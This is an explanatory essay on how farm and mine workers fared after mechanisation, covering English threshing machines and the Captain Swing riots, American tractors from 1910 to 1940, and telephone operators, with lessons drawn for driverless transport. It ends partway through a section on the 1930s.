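# What happened to workers displaced by machines in mining and farming, and what it suggests for driverless transport

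## What displacement means and how to judge where workers ended up

Mechanisation, the use of machines for work that people or animals once did, has gone further in farming and mining than in most industries. In 1800 about three in four American workers were in farming. By 2022 farms provided little more than one in a hundred American jobs.

Writers draw opposite lessons from this history. Some hold that machines took over the drudgery and workers moved on to something better. Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, credit rising farm output with "freeing a large share of the population to enter nonfarm occupations". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, draws the general moral that technology makes lives better, not worse. In mining, Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's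 mining workforce*, reports that operators are redefining roles and retraining workers as they take up autonomous haulage, meaning mine trucks that drive themselves under the supervision of remote controllers. (The controllers often sit in a remote operations centre, a control room that may be in a distant city.)

Others hold that machines leave fewer jobs. According to the newsletter essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, technology "obliterated agricultural employment". Sen (2025), in *The roots of the crises facing American agriculture*, compares people whose jobs artificial intelligence now threatens to the redundant farmworkers of the last century. Casselman (2026), in *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho*, reports that economists hope earlier upheavals will help society prepare for AI. Forecasts about driverless trucks and taxis reflect the same disagreement.

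Both sides can be right, because the jobs that remain after a machine is introduced can be better even if there are fewer of them. A mine may end up with a few well-paid technicians where it once had hundreds of labourers. But we can't tell from either claim what happened to the labourers.

### The farm share of employment

The figure people cite most often is farming's share of American employment. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated the labour force for every tenth year. Farming had 73.7% of all workers in 1800 and slightly more than half in 1880. The 1800 count includes enslaved people, who made up over a quarter of the whole labour force. Sen recalls that *Fortune* magazine reckoned in 1948 that one American worker in seven fed the country. That is between the government figures of 17.1% for 1940 and 11.6% for 1950 in *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer,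 Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*. Ilg (1995) gives 1.7% for 1993, down from 6.4% three decades earlier, and Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, gives 1.2% for 2022.

| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of all workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.4 | 73.7% | Lebergott |
| 1850 | 4.5 | 54.8% | Lebergott |
| 1880 | 8.9 | 51.3% | Lebergott |
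| 1910 | 11.8 | 31.4% | Lebergott |
| 1940 | 9.6 | 17.0% | Lebergott |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 8.1% | Lebergott |
| 1993 | about 2 | 1.7% | Ilg |
| 2000 | | 1.9% | Dimitri and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2.6 (jobs) | 1.2% | Kassel |

The last three rows do not form a single series, because Ilg counts people by occupation, while Kassel counts jobs, including part-time ones. The Congressional Research Service's *How Many People Work in Agriculture in the United States?* (2025) lists official estimates of self-employed farmers that range from 553,000 to 3.2 million, depending on who counts as a farmer. The highest includes hobby farmers, people with other jobs and people who have largely retired. Small changes since the 1990s therefore mean little, but the long-term decline is beyond doubt.

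Farming's share of the workforce does not show what happened to individual workers. Between 1800 and 1910 the share fell by more than half, while the number of farm workers rose more than eightfold. Because other kinds of work grew faster, the share could have fallen this much without any farm worker losing a job. *Farms and Farm Structure*, by Olmstead and Rhode, reports the same pattern in the farm population, which grew from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910 as its share of the national population dropped from 44% to 35%.

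The number of farm workers halved between 1910 and 1960, but an occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job if fewer young people enter it than retire. When a farmer retires and his son becomes a teacher, farming's share of employment falls, just as it does when a machine puts a labourer out of work. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) tried to measure how much of the worldwide decline in that share came from younger generations choosing other work. Using census and survey data on men aged 25 to 59 in dozens of countries, they separated men who left farming during their working lives from younger generations who were less likely to start. The younger generations accounted for nearly half of the decline, or about 40% after allowing for the effects of age. Porzio and colleagues attribute much of this to schooling, since generations with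 more education were less likely to farm. Their results don't show whether the men who left farming in mid-career did well.

### Push and pull

Workers leave an industry either because machines force them out (push) or because better jobs elsewhere draw them away and machines fill the gap (pull). Both end with fewer workers and more machines, but a worker who left the farm for a city wage has presumably gained by moving, while one whose task has vanished has to take whatever work is available.

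Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, built an economic model with both push and pull and applied it to twelve industrialised countries since the nineteenth century. Push comes from better farm technology combined with Engel's law, the regularity that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer. When farms can grow more food than people want to buy, they need fewer workers. Pull comes from better industrial technology, which raises what a worker can earn outside farming. Pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. That leaves out the four decades between, when American farm employment fell by about 45%. The model also describes whole economies, so it cannot show whether one county's labourers, or one family's children, were pushed or pulled.

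Migration from farms to cities depended on the cities having work, and it sometimes reversed. Olmstead and Rhode note that between 1931 and 1933, in the worst years of the Great Depression, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

### Counting the jobs

Displacement is the loss of a worker's job because a machine now does the task. It is only one entry in the account of what a machine does to employment:

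net change in jobs = − jobs removed + new roles + scale effect

A new role is a job that exists because of the machine, such as operator, mechanic or remote controller. The scale effect is the number of jobs that an employer keeps or adds because cheaper production leads to more output. The number of new roles per job removed is a convenient ratio for comparing episodes of very different size.

The scale effect is the easiest of these to overestimate. Suppose a mine needs *a* workers per thousand tonnes before the machine and *b* afterwards, while output goes from *Q* to *R* thousand tonnes. The change in employment is then

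*bR* − *aQ* = (*b* − *a*)*Q* + *b*(*R* − *Q*)

The first term on the right is the number of jobs removed, net of new roles, at the old level of output. The second is the scale effect, which depends on *b*, the new, smaller staffing rate. Employment stays level only if output grows by a factor of *a*/*b*. For example, if a machine cuts labour per tonne by two-thirds, employment falls unless output at least triples.

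A hypothetical quarry has 100 truck drivers, each earning $60,000 a year. The owner buys self-driving trucks, which remove 80 of the driving jobs and leave 20 on awkward routes. The trucks also create 12 new roles for controllers and technicians, each paying $90,000. At the old output, the quarry would now need 32 people. Stone becomes cheaper and output rises by a quarter, so the quarry needs another 8 people, all assumed to be drivers. The net change is −80 + 12 + 8 = −60 jobs. The ratio of new roles to driving jobs removed is 12/80, or 0.15, which is about one for every seven.

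The 40 people who now work there earn $69,000 on average, 15% more than before, but the wage bill has fallen from $6 million to $2.76 million. The owner's claim that the work is better paid and a union's claim that most of the jobs are gone would both be true.

Jobs and people also need separate counts. The new roles require training in electronics or software that few drivers have, so the quarry hires 7 outsiders and retrains 5 of its own drivers. Moving displaced workers to other jobs with the same employer, as with these 5, is called redeployment. Together with the 20 drivers who never lost their jobs and the 8 kept on because of the extra output, 33 of the original 100 still work at the quarry. The other 67 do not, although the net loss was only 60 jobs, because outsiders filled 7 of the new roles.

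Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give a more general account in *Automation and New Tasks*, based on tasks instead of jobs. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect, though a worker may lose some tasks and keep the job. A reinstatement effect works against displacement, as new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Higher productivity can also raise the demand for labour. These effects need not balance. From American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity growth had slowed.

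The wider literature is somewhat more optimistic about total employment. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s and found more support for the effects of technology that create jobs than for the one that removes them. But they counted studies rather than jobs, and they are cautious about concluding that the net effect is positive. Low-skill and production workers, the groups closest to farm labourers and miners, fared badly in their review.

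### Following the workers

To judge an episode of mechanisation, one needs to know how many jobs were lost, how many new roles appeared, what skills those roles needed, who filled them, and how the displaced workers later fared compared with similar workers not displaced by machines. The last question is usually the hardest to answer because employers and censuses routinely count jobs, but hardly anyone tracks the people who leave them.

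Displaced workers need to be compared with similar workers who were not displaced. Suppose that ten years on, 40 of the quarry's 67 former drivers have work, earning an average of $50,000 a year. The trucks are not to blame for all 27 who don't, because some would have retired, fallen ill or moved away anyway. If 50 out of 67 similar drivers at a quarry without the new trucks have work, earning an average of $58,000, the fair estimate is that the trucks left 10 more people out of work and lowered the average pay of those still working by $8,000 a year.

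Judging where workers ended up also means separating incumbents, who were already doing the job when the machine arrived, from new entrants, who started work afterwards and were often the incumbents' children. Their fortunes can differ sharply, and the clearest demonstration comes from outside mining and farming. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) studies American telephone operators, nearly all of them young women, who connected calls by hand until AT&T replaced them with dial equipment, one city at a time, between 1920 and 1940. After a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The employment rate of young women there did not fall, because work for secretaries, typists and restaurant staff grew. The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than comparable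 women, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older operators in particular tended to leave the workforce. In manufacturing cities, and where the Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other work for new entrants.

Feigenbaum and Gross could follow these women because they had linked census data. Totals from two censuses ten years apart don't show what happened to each person. To find out, researchers search the later census for someone with the same name and birthplace who is ten years older. This method fails for people with common names and for women who changed their surname on marriage, which is why Feigenbaum and Gross turned to family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch. Researchers leave out anyone they cannot find, so they have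 to adjust for the possibility that the missing people differ from the rest.

Automation's effect on telephone operators is also unusually easy to isolate. One firm made the change on known dates, mainly because switching calls by hand had become too complicated in large markets, not because operators were scarce. The effect of farm machines is harder to isolate. A farmer may buy a machine because his labourers have already left for the city, and a simple comparison would then mistake their departure for an effect of the machine.

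Economists often deal with this by using an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects how much people use a machine but does not otherwise affect how workers fare. Rugged land is a typical choice, because heavy machinery works poorly on slopes. Suppose machine use is 40 percentage points higher in flat counties than in rugged ones, and farm labourers from the flat counties later earn 4% less. If ruggedness matters only through the machines, going from no machines to full use lowers later earnings by about 4/0.4, or 10%. That assumption is hard to satisfy. If rugged counties are also further from factories, their labourers have fewer other jobs to go to, and the estimate mixes the effects of machines and distance. Researchers can test for differences they think of, such as distance or soil, but they cannot rule out all others.

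## Threshing machines and English farm labourers, 1800–1850

Threshing, or beating grain loose from the harvested ears, was the first large farm task in which machines replaced English labourers. The first practical threshing machines appeared in Scotland in the 1780s. A century later, farmers threshed nearly all British grain by machine (Collins, 1972, *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*).

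Before threshing machines, men threshed sheaves on a barn floor with flails, two sticks joined by a strap. The job was hard and dusty, but it came when there was little field work. Collins estimates that it ran from October to March and took 20% to 30% of total labour. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that it provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They also quote a Canterbury landowner whose parish had 23 barns and no machines, and where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

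The Scottish inventor Andrew Meikle built the first effective threshing machine in 1786. A worker fed the corn between two rollers into a revolving drum, and beaters fixed to the drum knocked out the grain. Later models also raked out the straw and blew away the chaff. Horses walking in a circle usually powered the machine, though some farms used water or steam. Macdonald (1975), in *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*, gives a typical price of £100 to £150, when £15 would have been exorbitant for a plough.

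By 1850, according to Collins, six men with a two-horse machine could thresh 160 bushels of wheat in a ten-hour day, while a man with a flail managed five or six. The machine therefore cut the labour needed for 160 bushels from about 29 man-days to 6, a saving of four-fifths. An appendix to the manuscript of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the machines* gives a similar figure, based on farming surveys of the 1790s and 1810s. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones more than ten times, though the second figure rests on only three machines. Hand-turned machines saved no labour. Macdonald distrusts such figures because the writers who reported them were usually for or against the machine. Their cost estimates for three similar machines ranged from under 3d. to more than a shilling per quarter (eight bushels). But the two calculations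 agree and use evidence from different decades, so a fivefold gain is a reasonable figure for a good horse-powered machine.

At that rate, threshing would have employed as many people as before only if there had been five times as much grain to thresh, and the harvest limited how much there was. According to one claim of the time, the machine recovered 10% more grain than the flail, so the scale effect was small.

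### Why the north took up the machine first

Collins found that by 1815 threshing machines were standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland, while southern England still relied mainly on the flail. Macdonald argues that the main reason was the cost of labour. One farmer near the north-eastern coal ports complained that he could hardly find farm workers, because much higher wages for loading ships drew men away.

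The south had too many workers for the winter jobs available. Some southern farmers bought machines during the wars with France, when men were scarce, but about 250,000 soldiers and sailors came home after 1815, according to the encyclopedia entry *Captain Swing*. After that, machines did not save southern farmers much money, because labourers without work could claim poor relief from their parish, which farmers paid for through a local tax. A farmer who cut his wage bill could end up with a higher tax bill. Collins (1970), in *Harvest technology and labour supply in Britain, 1790-1870*, concludes that cheaper production was in many respects incompatible with full employment. Some farmers kept threshing by hand for this reason. One in Northamptonshire used his machine only when "my men had rather do anything else than thresh".

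### The Captain Swing riots

In late August 1830 crowds in Kent began to smash threshing machines. The unrest spread through southern and eastern England that autumn. Labourers demanded higher wages, burned barns and haystacks, and drove out poor relief officials. Farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented leader who gave the riots their name.

Caprettini and Voth use a database, compiled by a society of local historians, that lists more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, while the encyclopedia entry *Swing riots* gives more than 1,400. Counting is difficult partly because it is hard to decide which incidents belong to the riots. The University of Warwick's page *Captain Swing* warns that people often put separate local quarrels under the same label. Navickas describes in *Captain Swing in the North* how newspapers blamed Swing for two fires and the riots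 that followed even in Carlisle, close to Scotland.

Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830, according to the same database, and these attacks made up about one in six incidents. Macdonald uses an older count of 390 machines in 21 counties.

The government sent in the army and set up a special commission, which passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. The authorities also transported 481 people, according to *Swing riots*, mostly to Australia, and imprisoned several hundred more. *Tolpuddle and Swing* puts the number of trials at nearly 2,000.

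The rioters got some of what they wanted. Collins reports that many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers, some on their landlords' orders. In *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the 2020 study, Voth and Caprettini (2017) counted advertisements that mentioned threshing or mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. A parish at the average distance from a riot adopted 42% more machines than a parish that had a riot. The published article leaves this result out. Fear of riots is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that riots may have broken out where labour was cheapest and farmers had the least to gain from a machine.

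The machines came back. Collins found that they spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more workers for other tasks, and faster still from 1850, when labourers were leaving the countryside. At first many farmers threshed only their wheat by machine and kept using the flail for barley, to avoid putting too many men out of work at once.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have offered many other causes. Parliament's inquiry of 1834 blamed the system of poor relief. Later writers pointed to the bad harvest of 1830, competition from Irish migrants, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Another possible cause is enclosure, which turned common land into private fields. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on that land. Macdonald thinks the machines were more a focus for discontent than a major cause of it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote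 in 2015 that the part played by workers' fear of machines "has been greatly exaggerated".

Caprettini and Voth studied the link between threshing machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a machine, usually notices of farm sales, and added machines recorded in the official farming surveys. They found at least one machine in about 5% of parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and in 13.6% of the rest. The average parish had 0.31 riots, and each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more after allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riot. About three-quarters of the extra riots were not attacks on threshing machines.

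That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and places with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of a parish's land with heavy clay soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter land, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Parishes with only heavy soil are estimated to have 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine.

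The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally, because the roughly 600 machines Caprettini and Voth recorded would then have caused more riots than took place. Undercounting of machines probably explains much of the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If the records include only about one machine in nine, the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

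The method also assumes that clay soil affected riots only through the machines. Parishes with more and less clay had similar populations, occupations and spending on poor relief, and before 1830 they had similar amounts of arson and machine-breaking. According to *Rage against the machines*, the machines' effect would become statistically insignificant only if soil's other influences accounted for about three-quarters of its link with riots. These checks are less useful for ruling out something that first hurt wheat parishes in 1830, such as the bad harvest.

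In their simpler comparison, without the instrument, Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots hardly changed when they allowed for the weather of 1830 and the extent of enclosure. Complaints about tithes, the payments farmers owed to the church, made up only 2% of incidents. The researchers lacked the data to allow for anger at poor relief or for Irish migration. Their policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (2018), reports suggestive evidence that the link was weaker where relief was more generous. Their study makes a good case that machines contributed to the unrest, but it doesn't show that they mattered more than poverty. About nine in ten parishes with riots had no recorded machine, though many may have had one that left no trace.

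Poverty also seems to have increased the effect of the machines. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns, and then by how much common land had been enclosed. The figures below come from the manuscript's appendix.

| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35 |
| Farther from a manufacturing town | 0.46 |
| Nearer to a manufacturing town | 0.18 |
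| More common land enclosed | 0.56 |
| Less common land enclosed | 0.16 |

Caprettini and Voth interpret the first contrast as a sign that labourers near towns could leave instead of protesting, but the estimates don't show that anyone moved. Caprettini and Voth call the estimates suggestive, and they don't use the instrument, which is too weak in the smaller groups. Distance is a rough guide to whether a labourer could find other work, since the "nearer" group includes parishes more than 70 kilometres from a town, at least two days' walk.

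### New roles, and what the labourers turned to

The machines created few new roles, and most of those went to cheaper workers. Caprettini and Voth found that horses, women and boys replaced the men with flails, and that no new skilled occupations appeared on the farms. *Rage against the machines* gives women's pay at the time as about 37.5% of a man's, and children's as 25%. On some northern farms, the ordinary farm servants ran the machine when bad weather kept them from working outdoors.

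Building the machines provided some skilled work. Local millwrights, blacksmiths and carpenters made them to order, and Macdonald cites a list of 21 in Derbyshire, 16 of them made by builders living within 13 miles. In the eastern counties, owners of portable machines travelled from farm to farm and charged by the quarter. The owner fed the machine himself, while the farmer supplied the horses and the other workers. These roles required a trade or enough money to buy a machine, and few farm labourers had either. Nobody has counted the new roles, but one travelling owner could serve many farms, so there must have been very few for each job removed.

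Most displaced threshers lost their winter work but could still expect to be hired for the harvest. In parish returns from 1834, unemployment among farm labourers averaged 12.8% in winter and 6.7% in summer. The gap was about two percentage points wider for each machine recorded in a parish, while summer unemployment was no different. That is a small effect for a machine that replaced four-fifths of the labour in threshing. It may be an underestimate, because some parishes without a recorded machine probably had one, and many farmers had put theirs away by 1834. The returns also miss men who had some winter work but less than before.

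For many labourers the alternative to threshing was parish relief, which they resented. Collins describes the threshing floor as the labourer's "little freehold" and says that labourers preferred slow, badly paid work because it lasted longer. Moving was risky because a parish had no duty to support people from elsewhere, though historians disagree about how much this kept labourers from leaving for the towns.

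In 1834 the New Poor Law cut back relief for people living at home and pushed claimants towards the workhouse. Farmers often found it cheaper to keep a man in work than to support his family there. In five Norfolk districts the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20% between 1835 and 1840. Collins takes such figures as a sign of less winter unemployment, but the threat of the workhouse could have kept men from applying even if they had no work. His evidence from Northamptonshire is stronger. By 1849 only a few young labourers there were out of work in winter, in villages where 30 or 40 families had once depended on relief.

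None of this evidence tracks individual workers. The censuses of 1801 to 1831 give only parish totals, so researchers cannot trace threshers to their later occupations the way Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone operators. Trial records name rioters, but those tried were a small and probably unusual group. Parish figures also omit anyone who moved away, so a man who lost his threshing work in 1825 and left for Manchester does not appear in his old parish's unemployment figures for 1834, whether or not he was better off.

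## Tractors on American farms, 1910–1940

The tractor replaced horses, which worked for most of the farming year, whereas the threshing machine had replaced men at one winter task. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that American farmers kept 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. A mature horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and feed for farm horses and mules took about 22% of harvested American cropland. The animals also needed daily care, so the tractor saved labour in the stable as well as in the field.

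### From the wheat tractor to the row-crop tractor

Growing a field crop involves ploughing, planting, cultivating (working the soil between the growing plants, mainly to kill weeds) and harvesting. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow (break up the ploughed soil) and power other machines by a belt. But they rode low and their wheels were a fixed distance apart, so a farmer could not drive one through a field of young corn, cotton or potatoes without crushing the plants.

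Early tractors were much better suited to wheat, oats and hay than to row crops such as corn, which grow in wide rows and need cultivating. *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy* (Eisner, 2021) cites a contemporary estimate that a tractor with fixed wheels could do 77% of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat, but only 38% of those in growing row crops.

The United States had about 3,000 tractors in 1910. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced model, went on sale in 1917, and by 1929 there were about a million tractors on American farms. In 1924 the manufacturer International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which could cultivate between rows of growing crops. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that let the engine drive an implement while the tractor towed it. General-purpose tractors like this made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres,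 introduced in 1932, made it practical to haul loads with a tractor and to use it on widely separated fields.

By 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power on American farms, but they had spread unevenly. In the states from North Dakota to Missouri and Kansas, 8% of farms had a tractor in 1920 and 45% had one in 1940. From Kentucky to Mississippi, the share was still under 4% in 1940. The long argument over whether machines pushed workers off southern farms is mostly about the cotton picker, which came later.

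### How much labour the tractor saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year compared with horses. For the years up to 1944, they used Department of Agriculture estimates. For the later years, they calculated that farming the 1959 acreage of major crops at 1944 rates of work would have taken 3.67 billion more hours than farmers actually used, including 1.55 billion for work before the harvest. They credited the tractor with three-quarters of the saving before the harvest. They credited it with none of the saving at the harvest, because other new machines, such as combines, also contributed to it. They then added the drop in time spent on animals and subtracted the extra time spent on repairs.

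| Source of the saving | Million hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, up to 1944 | 940 |
| Care of horses and mules, up to 1944 | 760 |
| Field work before harvest, 1944–1959 (75% of 1,550) | 1,160 |
| Care of horses and mules, 1944–1960 | 680 |
| Extra repair and maintenance of tractors and related equipment | −100 |
| Total | about 3,440 |

These hours equal a year's work for 1.72 million workers at 2,000 hours each. That is 24.3% of farm employment in 1960 and 27.3% of the fall in farm employment from 1910 to 1960.

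The estimate is cautious. Farm workers typically worked 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year, so the same saving equals the labor of 1.9 to 2.1 million workers. A more generous estimate, which attributes to the tractor all of the later saving before the harvest and a quarter of the saving at the harvest, is about 4.35 billion hours. Nearly half of the saving in the cautious estimate came before 1944. By then, cars and trucks saved a further 1.5 billion hours a year, and farmers saved about 1.1 billion more because they had less feed to grow.

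Saving hours of labor did not always eliminate a job. A farmer who no longer had to feed and harness a team before breakfast gained an hour but kept his farm. The calculation also cannot show whether tractors pushed workers off farms or opportunities elsewhere drew them away. Many of them might have left even without the tractor.

The scale effect did little to keep people on the land. Total cropland stopped growing in 1920, so extra output had to come from better yields or from land that had fed horses. Feeding farm and city animals took the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode think the additional food almost certainly lowered farm prices and added to farmers' troubles between the wars.

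Some farmers who bought tractors expanded their farms. Among Illinois farmers who said in 1916 that their tractors were profitable, about a third had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44% of tractor buyers had done so. Once total cropland stopped growing, a farmer could usually expand only onto land that someone else had worked. The number of workers per farm stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 throughout the period, and Olmstead and Rhode use this ratio to calculate that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. Tractors therefore displaced farming families as well as hired workers.

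Eisner reports an estimate by the economists Steckel and White that the tractor had made the American economy about 8% bigger by 1954 than it would have been with the technology of 1910. White writes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that the machine "freed up millions of workers to be absorbed" by growing factories and services. Determining whether displaced workers were in fact absorbed, and at what wage, requires evidence about individuals.

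### What happened to farm workers in the Midwest

Three studies answer this question with linked census data. Eisner covers ten Midwestern states. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, covers most of the country and separates hired workers from farmers. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, look at the 1930s. The first two are dissertation chapters, and the third was published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023. All three rely on a feature of the land that made machines more or less useful.

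| Study | Men followed | Measure of machines | Feature of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisner | 1910 to 1930 and 1910 to 1940 | Tractors per 100 acres of farmland | Share growing wheat, rye or hay in 1910 |
| French | 1910 to 1920; sons to 1940 | Growth in value of farm equipment per acre, 1910–1920 | Ruggedness of the most fertile land |
| Boone and Wilse-Samson | 1930 to 1935 and 1940 | Suitability for mechanised farming | Average slope |

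Eisner used the mix of crops in 1910 as an instrument for tractor adoption, since it predicts where early tractors were useful. Comparing counties that had many tractors with counties that had few could have hidden harm to workers, because productive farms may have been both quicker to buy a tractor and more likely to hire. In her strictest test, she compared men who worked in farming in 1910 with other men in the same county, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole county equally.

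For each extra tractor per 100 acres, the men who had worked in farming were 15.7 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to have a job in 1930. They were 19 points more likely to be out of the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work.

One tractor per 100 acres is far more than most counties had. If a county's farms averaged 160 acres and a quarter of them owned a tractor, about the share in the Midwest in 1930, it would have had about 0.16 tractors per 100 acres. The fall in employment would then be about 2.5 points, which is noticeable but modest. The men were no more likely than their neighbours to have moved to another county, and slightly less likely to be working in a factory.

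Eisner reads this as a sign that older workers could not adapt to new tasks, but some may simply have retired. Everyone in the sample was 20 years older by 1930, and farm owners and hired workers are grouped together, so an owner who passed the farm to his son and stopped work at 62 counts the same as a labourer whom nobody would hire. By 1940 the effect on employment had shrunk to a quarter of its earlier size. Some of the older men had died by then, and differences between counties may have evened out.

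For boys under 18 living on farms in 1910, each extra tractor per 100 acres raised the chance of working in farming, compared with other local boys, by 38 percentage points in 1930 and 33 points in 1940. At the more realistic number of tractors, the increase was 5 or 6 points. Their chance of having a job in 1940 did not change. They were less likely to have left their home county or attended high school, and they earned less in wages. But they were more likely to have income from other sources, which suggests that many of them were running farms. Eisner concludes that farming adjusted to the tractor between generations rather than within a worker's life.

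Eisner's own checks weaken the case that tractors caused the differences in employment. She still found sizeable differences among men matched between 1900 and 1910, before tractors were common, so counties that grew small grains were already changing for other reasons. Wheat prices also soared during the First World War and collapsed after 1920, which would have hurt farm workers in those counties more than their neighbours in town. Eisner allowed for the number of banks and for farm values around 1910, but this can remove only part of the problem. In most of her tests, the three crops also gave inconsistent results when she used each as a separate instrument.

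In an earlier draft, *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?*, Eisner (2019) reported that for every farm resident exposed to tractors in 1910, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while local manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. The dissertation instead finds no strong pattern of migration. It finds that older men stopped working and that children were more likely to stay in farming. Both sets of findings could be true if the draft's figures describe the net change in a county's population, because a county's farm population can fall when fewer people arrive.

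### Hired workers and farmers

French used rugged land as his instrument. He measured how much the ground rose or fell between each point on a 10-metre grid and its eight neighbours, then averaged the result over each county's most fertile land. He compared counties within the same state and controlled for soil quality, warmth and larger-scale hilliness.

Two checks support the method. Rugged counties were no less productive per farm worker than smooth ones in 1900, but by 1920 they had fallen behind. The instrument also shows no link between farm machinery and job changes among office workers or labourers outside farming. There would be a link if smooth counties had simply had a stronger economy.

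French then followed men in farm work from 1910 to 1920. In counties where the value of farm equipment per acre grew one standard deviation faster than average (faster than in roughly five out of six counties), hired workers were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave farming. About half of all hired workers left during the decade. For farmers and their relatives, the increase was only 2.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the instrumental variable, he found no link between machinery and leaving, so the result depends heavily on the method.

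The hired workers who left took worse jobs than other men who left farming, but they did not become unemployed in greater numbers or move away. Among those who had left by 1920, workers from counties with more new machinery were in occupations that paid about 10% less, though that estimate is weak. The smaller number of them who still had jobs in 1940 reported wages about a third lower than similar leavers from other counties. Still, hired workers who left were in occupations with average pay of $1,046, compared with $777 for all men who had been hired workers in 1910. So the displaced men did worse than others who left, but not necessarily worse than if they had stayed.

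Lower ability does not seem to explain the pay gap, since displaced workers were as likely to be literate, the only measure available, as others who left farming. When French valued occupations at national instead of local wages, about three-quarters of the gap disappeared. Men who left farming in the same county at the same time probably competed for the same local jobs and lowered the pay.

Farmers' return on their labour, after deducting the cost of land, buildings and equipment, was about 27% higher in the county with faster growth in machinery. Hired workers as a group, including those who stayed in farming, saw no clear change in pay.

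The effects reached the next generation. French traced boys who were 12 or younger in 1910 to the 1940 census, the first to record wages. Farmers' sons who worked outside farming earned about 17% more if they came from a county with more new machinery. Hired workers' sons from these counties earned about the same on average as those from other counties. Among the sons of men who had left farming by 1920, those from counties with more new machinery earned about 24% less. This last estimate is imprecise, and because it compares only men whose fathers had left, it may partly reflect differences between the fathers.

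To weigh these gains and losses, French built a model of workers choosing between occupations and simulated 30,000 of them twice, with and without the new machinery. About 84% were better off over their lifetimes with the machinery, and about 16% were worse off. The losses totaled 11% of the gains. The figure is 18% if children alive at the start are excluded, because they could choose an occupation after much of the upheaval had passed. The winners could therefore have compensated the losers and kept most of their gains.

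These figures are rough. The model reproduces the extra departures of hired workers almost exactly, because French adjusted it to do so. But its division of workers between occupations in 1910 is far from the real one, and it predicts that farm labourers' pay barely rises with age, although the 1940 census shows a large increase. The linked data also under-represent the people most at risk. Black men made up 16% of the farm workers French wanted to study but only 9% of those he could match.

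### The 1930s

Hired workers who left farming between 1910 and 1920 could usually find another local job, but in the early 1930s many could not. The farm population fell by 1.5 million between 1920 and 1927, then rose by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, as people left the towns and fewer farm people moved to town.

Despite the increase, mechanised farms lost many people. Boone and Wilse-Samson matched 9.3 million men between the 1930 and 1940 censuses, and the 1940 census also asked where people had lived in 1935. Farm residents in counties with smoother land, where farms had more machinery, were more likely to leave the county between 1930 and 1935, by about two percentage points for each standard deviation of smoothness. But they were no more likely to move off farms, and many went to other farms.

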